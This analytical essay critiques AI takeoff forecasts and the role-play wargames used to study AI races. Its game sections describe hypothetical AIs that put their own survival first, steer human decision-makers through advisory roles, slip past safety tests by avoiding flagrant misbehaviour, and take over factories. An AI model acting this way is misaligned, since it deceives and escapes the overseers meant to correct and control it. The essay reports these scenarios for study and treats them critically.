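*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), distinguishes feedback loops partly by their delays, such as the time needed to train a new model or build a chip factory.

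The infinity does matter when it determines a forecast's date. On the faster curve in *AI 2027*, time horizons became infinite after 45 months, so any threshold, however demanding, would be reached before then. If the modellers had set a minimum time for each generation, the date would have depended much more on the threshold. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

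A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous even if research did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, companies would make as much progress each year as they previously made in ten.

### One number for capability

Most models describe an AI's capability with a single number, and the choice of number can make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose an AI fails on 4% of tasks this year and its failure rate falls by one percentage point each year.

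| Year | Failure rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 25 |
| 2 | 3% | 33 |
| 3 | 2% | 50 |
| 4 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 0% | Infinite |

The same machine's failure rate falls steadily while its number of tasks per failure shoots up to infinity. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the right-hand column. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long they were, but it could still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

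Whether progress is exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a factor of about 1.8 each year. A forecaster who reports that "capability is growing exponentially" therefore has to give the scale.

A single number also combines what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow and broad capability. Narrow capability helps AI find better algorithms, while broad capability makes it useful in the wider economy. Whether broad capability speeds up along with the algorithms depends on how much each algorithmic improvement adds to it.

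Suppose algorithmic efficiency accelerates as in the 17-month example, but each doubling adds only half as much broad capability as the previous one:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Points of broad capability gained | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Algorithmic progress could accelerate while growth in broad capability slows down if AI companies can easily generate practice problems in programming but have little data on other kinds of work.

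Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the gains are currently shrinking. The ECI has risen by roughly the same amount for each doubling of training compute across many orders of magnitude, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This is reasonable evidence for the skills that benchmarks cover, but the ECI could miss a slowdown in other skills. Cunningham and colleagues also note that narrow progress might lead to broader progress. An AI that works only on optimising benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every field.

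### Short spurts of progress

Algorithmic efficiency also combines many things into one number, which can hide rapid growth in one of them. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, overall efficiency still improves less than twofold.

Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in the process, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. The next tenfold improvement adds only 9%. A forecaster who saw the first improvement and expected the second to help as much would predict training to become 3.3 times as efficient.

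The feedback loop weakens at the same time. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the hundredfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.01%, so the loop has lost 98% of its strength even if nothing else has changed.

A spurt can also end because a process gets close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take more resources to test. Early figures from the areas where AI helps most could then give a misleading impression of its overall effect.

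But a spurt in one area may lead to a spurt in another. Once a single process accounts for 99% of the compute, the company has a strong incentive to put its AI researchers on it. Whether growth continues depends on how good they are at that work, which we can't infer from the earlier spurt.

### Algorithms that need more compute

Growth equations usually assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

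Most individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but when the researchers combined the changes, they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even after they included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that matter more at larger scales. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, a standard design for language models before 2017, to transformers, the design behind today's models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that, with the compute available in 2023, even an early transformer was 352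 times as efficient as an LSTM.

They estimated a 3,360-fold gain from all improvements together. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of it.

An effect like this can make growth in compute look like continuing algorithmic progress. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage over the old one doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and a company's compute grows tenfold every year. The company's efficiency relative to the old algorithm then doubles every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the new algorithm. The apparent algorithmic progress would stop if the company stopped buying chips.

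Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured efficiency growth of the same series of models depended on the baseline. Growth was 63% a year when they compared the models with LSTMs, but zero when they compared them with ordinary transformers, because the models' advantage over ordinary transformers stayed at a factor of two.

Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A · T, where T is training compute. They replace it with min(A, T) · T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. With made-up values, the formulas give:

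| Situation | T | A | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms 1,000 times better | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Then ten times the compute | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 1 million |

Under the alternative formula, the better algorithms don't increase capability until the company has more compute. Until then, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms is zero, so the feedback loop is broken however high the return to research is. The calibration that put the threshold for acceleration at 15% per ECI point also assumed that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect, so it might not hold if progress depends on scale.

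Automated researchers might also miss the best ideas. If an algorithm helps only in large training runs, it can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. A million AI researchers with few chips might test it, see no benefit and discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues reply to their own example that companies may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept buying more compute. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed supply of chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A rapid takeoff would then still be possible, but past progress would be a poor guide to its speed.

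The experiments are good evidence that small-scale and large-scale progress differ, but weaker evidence of how much. The largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so the estimates for 2023 are very long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and that someone might still find better settings for them. Their work stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and progress since then could depend on scale more or less than they found.

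### Whether the mathematics adds anything

A more basic objection is that formulas can disguise guesses. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight (2025) compares two ways of making a forecast. In the first, the forecaster thinks hard and makes up some numbers. In the second, the forecaster also makes up a model and puts the numbers into it. People find the second kind of forecast harder to dispute, but only because the mathematics makes it harder to see what the invented numbers mean.

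According to dynomight, mathematics helps most when the rules are well understood and their consequences are complicated. Climate models meet both conditions, because scientists broadly understand how air, oceans and ice behave, but nobody can work out all the interactions in their head. By contrast, a simulation to forecast the number of countries with nuclear weapons would have to cover the politics of much of the world, and dynomight would put more trust in a skilled forecaster who started from the historical rate.

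The time-horizon forecast in *AI 2027* is simpler still, because it mostly extends one line on a graph. dynomight thinks the mathematics made that forecast look weaker than it was. Critics could find technical flaws in the model, but those flaws were no reason to expect measured time horizons to stop rising.

As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 plausible curves by hand on a graph of time horizons at 80% success and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year. The median dates were early 2032 for month-long tasks, late 2034 for year-long tasks and late 2037 for ten-year tasks. Dynomight sees the method's advantage as forcing forecasters to make their assumptions completely explicit.

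Only 54% of the curves reached the threshold for ten-year tasks by 2050, yet the published table puts the 90th percentile at 2045. Both figures can be right only if the percentiles leave out the curves that didn't reach the threshold. If we count all 50 curves, the median is between 2045 and 2050, about a decade later than the published median.

Readers can find this problem because dynomight published the numbers. Lifland defended publishing the *AI 2027* model on similar grounds, and publication did let titotal challenge its assumptions one by one. Zvi argues in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that most other claims about AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny.

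*The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, defends the use of imperfect forecasts in policy. It argues that a plan that works well however fast AI develops may not exist, or may not be particularly good in any possible future. People who have to decide now therefore need some view of which future is more likely. This is a good argument for having a forecast, but a hand-drawn forecast would meet the same need.

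Mathematics has a clearer advantage when several quantities affect one another. For instance, a short calculation can show that progress in software and chips accelerates when they advance together, even though each would slow down alone. This is hard to see from two curves drawn by hand. dynomight accepts that such a model could explore many more futures than a person can.

Nobody understands the rules of AI research as well as scientists understand the physics of the atmosphere. We can still use a model to work out reliably what follows from its assumptions, such as that growth fades when the strengths of the feedback loops add up to less than 1, but predicting a date to the nearest month requires exact values for inputs that are often guesses.

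### Pauses, laws and wars

Most takeoff models also leave out events that could slow AI development, such as governments passing restrictive laws, companies agreeing to a pause, or a war cutting off the supply of chips.

Such decisions can change a forecast considerably. Suppose 60 out of 100 simulations reach full automation by the end of 2028, but in half of those 60, rapid progress would alarm governments enough to stop it. The probability of full automation by that date then falls from 60% to 30%.

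A modeller who applied the same chance of a pause to every simulation would overestimate the probability of full automation, because pauses are most likely when progress is fastest. If governments intervened in only 10% of the slower cases, the average chance of a pause would be 34%. Applying that average to the 60 fast cases would give a 40% probability of full automation.

Some obstacles can arise without anyone deciding against AI as such. Citing *The Economist*, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. They add that if progress continues to depend on compute, even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and slow chip purchases.

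Modellers can reply that their forecasts are conditional. A government considering a pause needs to know what would happen without one, and a model that includes the pause can't show that. This defence is sound as long as the condition is clear. With "no deliberate slowdown", for example, it is unclear whether the forecast allows for residents blocking a data centre.

### Checking a model

Readers can test many takeoff models without rebuilding them, for example by changing the form of an equation while keeping everything the data support. In the 17-month example, replacing the power law with a logarithm leaves the early doublings almost unchanged but delays tenfold growth to 44 months. The data on recent progress are therefore not enough to support the earlier date.

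Another check is to remove one part of the model. Chan and colleagues' example assumes that more efficient AI provides more researchers. If we keep the number of researchers fixed and leave β at 1.01, each doubling takes slightly more than twice as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 200 years instead of 17 months. The short timescale depends on the extra researchers, so it matters whether they could make progress without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu were unable to settle this.

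Another way to catch a misleading model is to look for inputs that should matter but don't. In the *AI 2027* simulation, cutting the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds had little effect on the most likely date, which showed that the shape of the curve was determining it.

Once readers have found the assumption that the result depends on, they can work out the result under each reasonable version of that assumption. In the 17-month example, tenfold growth takes 17 months with the power law and 44 months with the logarithm. Growth never reaches tenfold if a fixed supply of chips makes the extra researchers useless.

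## Role-play games about the race to advanced AI

Role-play games cover the political decisions that takeoff models mostly leave out. The organisers ask somebody to play the president, give that person news of a fast takeoff and watch what happens, instead of guessing how likely a president is to stop it.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives four conditions that make a game worth the effort: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody has a complete list of the options, the parties are in conflict, and large changes are likely. The last condition matters because forecasters can extrapolate small changes from past examples. A race to build advanced AI meets all four conditions.

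### How a game runs

Avin and colleagues describe a game for eight players. Two play China's president and defence minister, and two play their American counterparts. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and Alphabet, which owns Google.

Each turn begins with negotiation. Players then choose both public and secret actions. For example, the American president might announce a treaty on AI safety while secretly ordering the theft of a Chinese model.

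Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent", which it can assign to research or products. Research moves it along a technology tree, a diagram in which earlier inventions unlock later ones. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project, and the dice determine whether the project succeeds. Talent can move between organisations, so a company that poaches a rival's researchers rolls more dice and the rival rolls fewer.

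The game master works out the combined result of all these actions, tells the players what their characters would know and starts the next turn. The rules also include a score for "world chaos", or global instability, which reflects the wider harm AI does.

After the last turn, the game master opens a debrief by revealing what happened in secret. Players then judge how well they served their characters' goals, say what surprised them and record any rulings they disagreed with, so that the game master's interpretation of the session isn't the only one.

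### Intelligence Rising

The eight-player game grew into Intelligence Rising. Its designers had started in 2018 with free role-play, in which players chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for. Within two years they had held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. A free role-play game typically had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years.

The designers encouraged players to be somewhat adventurous. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. People sometimes make unlikely decisions, so a game in which everyone always made the most likely move would make the future look too predictable.

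Free-form games produced imaginative histories that were hard to compare. In one, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the game master decided how technology advanced. The story ended in 2035 with AGI, universal basic income, Chinese plans for a small city on Mars and an unemployment rate of 17.1%. The unemployment figure was part of the game master's story, not a measurement, despite its decimal place.

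The designers fixed the roles and added the technology tree and the dice so that games would be similar enough to search for patterns. The version described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. It takes four to five hours. The designers have tried to make it much shorter, but one of them, Ross Gruetzemacher, told Axios that "it just doesn't work".

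*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games from 2020 to 2024 and on three game masters' accounts of what tended to happen. Technology companies generally raced one another and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Teams stole one another's models. Cooperation often came late, and several teams could reach the most advanced AI at about the same time. According to Axios, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

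If theft is as easy in reality as in the games, takeoff models that follow a single leading company leave out an important factor. A rival that steals the leader's best AI model immediately matches the leader's capability, although it still needs enough chips to run many copies. Late cooperation would matter more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, because governments that need a year to negotiate a treaty can finish one during a five-year takeoff but not during a nine-month one.

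But some of these patterns may come from the rules. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to create competition, which they say pushes players towards more creative solutions. A race in such a game is therefore weak evidence that real companies would race, and 43 games with similar rules don't make it much stronger. What players do once they are racing, such as neglecting safety or attacking the leader, is more informative because the rules leave those choices open.

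The facilitators' memories are another weak point, because dramatic sessions are easier to remember than dull ones and a facilitator who expects a race is more likely to notice one. Three of the study's four authors had also designed the early game, so they had reason to find it informative.

The designers acknowledge several limitations. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants but little idea of what the head of an AI lab does. The number of available options can also overwhelm players as AI advances in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that AI is changing so fast that even experts find it hard to understand the field as a whole. A technology tree from 2020 could easily include the wrong inventions or put the right ones in the wrong order.

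Gruetzemacher also told Axios that the race was very sensitive to who held power in the United States, so the average of four years of games is hard to apply to any particular government. The games also cannot establish whether real leaders will follow the same patterns.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs a game that starts much closer to superintelligence. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided the game. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of that scenario.

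Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers intend. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests if it had to choose.

He also had to play a character that would soon be far more intelligent than he was, and he points out that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's. If the humans win such a game, it may be only because a person was playing the AI. An AI victory avoids this objection, but it can be misleading if the game master gives the AI abilities that a real one wouldn't have.

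Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who simplified the AI Futures Model, played two versions of the game. The humans easily won "Plan A", in which the American government is more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The AIs easily won "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and considers both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable.

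Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China expects to lose the race, so it will accept almost any American proposal that gives it a share of the benefits. But when China proposes the pause, it has little to offer if the United States doesn't care about the risk. In the game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

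China was also short of time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought it could have played more aggressively.

The AIs exploited human disagreements. Once they passed a certain level of capability, every important decision-maker needed AI advisers, and the AIs used that role to advance their own goals. American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. Kwa wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

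The two sessions are a weak comparison because they may have differed in more than which government was cautious. For example, the AI's goals came from a random draw, which in "Optimal China" produced an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. A different draw might have let the humans win. The argument about bargaining positions is more convincing than the two results, and it doesn't depend on either game.

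### Rehearsing an AGI crisis

Governments and their advisers have also begun to use such exercises. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise on possible futures for AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the exercise and recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it describes its findings as preliminary.

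The American research organisation RAND has the largest programme. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. Around the time the first results came out in October 2025, team member Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios. These runs took more than 1,400 hours of players' time in total.

RAND keeps its games short so that it can repeat them with different people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and respond to a prepared crisis over two turns. In this scenario, they play senior members of the US National Security Council and discuss what to recommend to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and a notetaker records the discussion.

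The scenario opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the next turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have since spread around the world and started taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on who was behind the attack, and the responses were incompatible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to preempt a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore alienate the country whose help it most needed to contain the AI.

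Players in every run wanted to know who the attacker was, as expected, because the designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The conflict between the responses is more informative because it suggests preparing measures that make sense whoever is responsible. Players mentioned stronger defences for critical infrastructure and plans to disable dangerous robots.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a crisis that is closer to a takeoff. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted an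 aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

RAND's largest published series, by number of runs, is about misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players' top priority was better surveillance for new diseases. This finding is useful for health policy but has little bearing on how a takeoff would unfold.

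### Who sets the pace

None of these games can show how fast a takeoff would be, because the designer usually decides how fast AI improves. In the session Adler describes, the pace came from *AI 2027*. RAND's Robot Insurgency is set 12 to 18 months in the future, but players have to assume that technology has changed little apart from what the scenario specifies.

Intelligence Rising gives players more influence, since they choose where to put their talent. But the designers still choose the inventions on the tree, the odds of success and the length of a turn. In a hypothetical example, AGI is four inventions away, and a company rolls three dice each turn and completes an invention if at least one die succeeds. The table shows how long AGI takes on average.

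| Rolls that count as a success | If a turn is one year | If a turn is two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |

The players behave identically in all four cases, so a forecaster's report that "AGI arrived after about five years in our games" would reflect a choice about dice.

Even if a hundred sessions of the AI Futures exercise all reached superintelligence in 2027, they would add no evidence for that date. Players may still think they have seen evidence, because spending an afternoon in a scenario makes it easier to imagine.

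One informative way players can affect the pace is by deciding to slow down. Players chose the pause in "Plan A" under pressure, although the organisers had given them an unusually cautious American government.

Players' reactions also depend on how fast AI advances. China had nine months in Kwa's game, and in Two Moonshots the players' advice changed with the time they thought was left. Organisers could study this by running the same scenario with several groups, giving some nine months until superintelligence and others three years. If the groups with three years usually agreed on a pause and the others usually didn't, forecasters would learn how much political agreement depends on the pace of AI development.

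### Whether role-play predicts decisions

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Avin and colleagues make the stronger claim that role-play has a good record in forecasting. Their main evidence comes from experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green.

Green used real conflicts, such as disputes between unions and employers, and compared forecasts with what the parties had actually decided. *Role Play Works* summarises his first study, in which participants chose the most likely decision from a list. Some were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how rational parties choose when the result depends on what others do, and some were students who used their own judgment. Other students acted out the dispute in the roles of the parties, and their decision served as the forecast.

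Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, later extended the comparison from five such conflicts to eight.

| Who made the forecast | Correct, five conflicts | Correct, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% |
| Students using their own judgment | 27% | 32% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 61% | 62% |

Role-play was right about twice as often as either alternative. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, notes that the game theorists' 28% was no better than chance. Role-play seems to be more accurate because the participants interact. Avin and colleagues cite further work in which both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. One person has trouble working out how several people with different aims will respond to one another, but a group can find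 out by playing the roles.

To test whether his choice of conflicts had put game theory at a disadvantage, Green added three of the types that game theorists preferred, and the overall result hardly changed. Armstrong thinks other biases in the original design favoured game theory, so that the true advantage of role-play was probably larger, but he isn't a neutral judge because he also worked with Green on role-play. Green's comparison tested forecasts by game theorists, so it can't show what a thorough mathematical analysis of each conflict would have achieved.

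A more serious limitation is that the 62% comes from only eight conflicts, with 105 role-plays in total, or about 13 per conflict. If two or three of the eight were unusually easy to act out, the average could be well above what role-play would achieve on other conflicts. In related work, Green tested a cheaper method, in which people forecast by systematically comparing a conflict with similar past cases. They were right 45% of the time, but the method is hard to use for a takeoff, which has no close precedent.

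The experiments also differ from AI games in ways that probably make AI games less accurate. Green's participants chose from a list of possible decisions in a fixed situation. In an AI game, players invent their own options, and each decision changes the situation for the next one. Suppose a game predicts each important decision correctly 62% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of predicting five in a row correctly is then only about 9% (0.62^5 ≈ 0.09). Organisers also can't recruit anyone who resembles a superintelligence, which is one of the most important characters in the AI Futures exercise.

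Green's results therefore support using role-play to forecast a single human decision, such as whether an American government would back a company that claimed to have AGI. They give little reason to trust the final state of a long game as a forecast. RAND's short exercises are closer to what Green tested than Intelligence Rising is, even though RAND doesn't use them to forecast.

### Who plays, and who rules

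Organisers rarely get real presidents and chief executives to play. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and only seven had held the most senior posts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all 11 came from government.

Players' inexperience may be less of a problem, because Green's role-players were students and still forecast more accurately than the experts. But his conflicts involved familiar motives, such as wanting higher pay, and a student can imagine being on strike more easily than running a lab whose AI has just started to improve itself.

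People who choose to play a game about an AI crisis may also take the danger more seriously than real leaders would. Some of RAND's invitations went to policymakers who had already expressed an interest in AI or worked on it. Smith and colleagues deliberately included officials from many agencies, which helps, but officials with no interest in AI are still unlikely to attend, and they might well be involved in a real crisis.

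Game masters influence the result even more directly. Avin and colleagues write that in the early free games, the consequences of players' actions depended heavily on the facilitator's own "world model". If the American team sabotages a Chinese data centre, for example, one game master might rule that China loses six months, and another that China retaliates against Taiwan and the world loses its main supply of advanced chips. The rest of the game would then be largely about the consequences of that ruling.

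Dice make rulings less personal, but somebody still has to judge the odds. Time pressure makes that judgment harder. One participant in an AI Futures session that lasted more than six hours wished the response to creative strategies didn't depend on quick calls by a busy game master. The same player thought a 90-minute game at METR about research with future AI had taught them about as much as the longer session.

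Designers also decide how many AIs a game has. In "Optimal China", around five factions of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power. A reader of Kwa's account argued that thousands or millions of AIs with different goals were more likely, because the same model can pursue different aims under different instructions. Someone involved in the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed, so most AIs would have little influence. If the reader is right, the humans might have faced AIs that were much less united.

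Repeating a game would show how much its outcome depends on the players and the rulings, but long games are expensive to repeat. Even RAND's samples are small. If half of all possible groups would recommend working with China, four groups out of four would still recommend it in one series out of 16. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. That makes sense if the aim is to find neglected problems, but it makes the runs harder to compare. For a forecast, it would be better to keep the scenario fixed and count how many groups made each choice.

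### Language models as players

Language models make these games easier to repeat. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which models can play every role, including the game master. Each player model reads the history of the game and a short description of its character, then writes what the character would do. The game master model combines the players' plans into a story of the next month or year. The developers add the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" to make this model produce events that nobody planned, such as riots.

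One test of Snow Globe used an existing exercise about responding to an AI incident. The exercise can take a small group of people 20 minutes or more, but Snow Globe, using a single model in place of the group, finished it in less than a minute on consumer hardware.

In another test, two invented countries claimed the same province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to pursue national goals even if that meant starting a war. They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were told to avoid war, in four when only one was, and in 14 when neither was.

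Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously. Four wars in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the share of wars stayed at 20%, 2,000 runs would narrow that range to about 18% to 22%. But that would measure how often the model writes a story with a war in it, which may have little to do with how often real leaders would fight. All 2,000 runs would reflect the tendencies of one model, whereas 20 groups of people would bring 20 different sets of experience.

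Some evidence suggests that models are poor substitutes for human players. Hogan and Brennen cite an earlier wargame experiment in which models chose from prewritten options and were judged "inadequate at accounting for player backgrounds". In other words, a model playing a retired general didn't differ from one playing a diplomat in the way that people with those careers would.

Hogan and Brennen present their own result as a contrast, because the leaders' characters clearly affected the outcome. But they had told the models directly how to feel about war, so a model that follows instructions should behave differently. Inferring from someone's career how that person would act in a crisis is much harder, and a realistic game about AI would require nearly every player to do this.

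Model teams also leave out much of the discussion that happens in a human group. In Snow Globe, each member of a team answers separately and a designated leader combines the answers. RAND learned a good deal from disagreements among players, for example over how to treat China, and this setup can't produce them. The game master model sometimes repeated itself from one turn to the next or invented plans that the players hadn't made.

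These experiments are old for this field. Among small, open models, Hogan and Brennen got their best results from one that could run on a gaming laptop. Current models write far more coherent stories, which should reduce repetition and invented plans. But they don't necessarily behave more like a particular president, since an AI can become better at strategy while becoming less like the people it is supposed to imitate.

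People and models can also play together. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which intelligence officers try out future ways of working with AI assistants. Snow Globe lets a person take over any player's role, so organisers could give the same scenario to several groups of people and to several hundred groups of models. If people and models made similar choices, organisers could use model-only games in place of human sessions they lack the time or money to hold.

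## Rehearsing research with AI that does not yet exist

In most games about the AI race, the designers decide how fast AI improves. In another kind of game, players estimate how much faster people would work with a stronger AI. They pretend to have one, simulate a few ordinary working days, and judge how much they got done. Forecasters need these estimates because nobody can run a trial with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

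### METR's two-hour game

Kwa ran such a game at METR and described it in *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (2026). A manager and two researchers played themselves, with their current priorities, and pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best real models had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected models with the 200-hour horizon in 12 to 18 months.

Everything else stayed as it was in February 2026. The rest of the world had ordinary AI, outsiders answered emails at their usual speed, and the players' job was still to evaluate the models that existed then.

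Kwa set rules for the imaginary AI. It worked twice as fast as the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6. When tasks were clearly defined and their results easy to check, it succeeded at 50% of those that would take a person 200 hours and 80% of those that would take 40 hours. It wrote as well as a junior METR employee if it had the relevant context. For messier work, Kwa, as game master, decided how well the AI did.

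Each turn covered half a day and took 15 minutes. The players discussed their plans for five minutes, then spent ten minutes simulating about five hours of work. They all typed into a shared spreadsheet at once, recording what they and their AI agents did each hour. Kwa watched the entries, asked for explanations, estimated how long a person would need for each task and decided whether the AI would succeed. In an earlier version he had scored each task for messiness and rolled for success, but that was too slow for three players who each took 16 or more actions.

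The three players completed four turns, or two simulated days. Most of them, meaning at least two, thought they had done one to two weeks of work, which Kwa reports as roughly three to five times their February 2026 output. Doing a five-day week of work in two days is an uplift of 2.5 times, slightly below that range.

### Where the exponent of 0.39 comes from

Kwa used the lower estimate to relate uplift to time horizon. A 200-hour horizon is about 17 times as long as a 12-hour one. If uplift is a power of the horizon, the exponent x has to satisfy:

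17^x = 3

x = log 3 / log 17 ≈ 0.39

Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies output by about 1.31. A modeller could use this formula to turn a forecast of time horizons into a forecast of research speed. In the 17-month example, λ − β was also 0.39, but this is a coincidence.

Kwa says he doesn't want to emphasise the estimate, and the formula is even weaker. It relies on a single guess about an imaginary AI, and small changes in that guess make a large difference further along the curve. The table extends the formula to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

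| Uplift at 200 hours | Exponent | Implied uplift at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 19 |

The players' range of 3 to 5 therefore becomes 7 to 19. The power law is also an assumption. If each doubling of the horizon added the same amount to uplift, instead of the same percentage, an uplift of 3 at 200 hours would become 4.6 at 2,000 hours, not 7.

The players' estimate is relative to February 2026, when they were already using AI, so it leaves out any earlier gains. If AI had already raised their output by half, a further threefold gain would bring it to 4.5 times what it would be without AI. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift, but according to The Indian Express that is relative to working without AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the players' estimate. It is also unclear how much AI was already helping. In July 2026, Kwa inferred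 from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled its researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

### What took up the players' time

Kwa found the descriptions of work more interesting than the estimate. Agents carried out ideas as soon as the players had them, so there was no time to develop an idea before trying it. The players spent their time understanding results on easy tasks and checking the agents' work on hard ones. By the second day, one player was fully occupied just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

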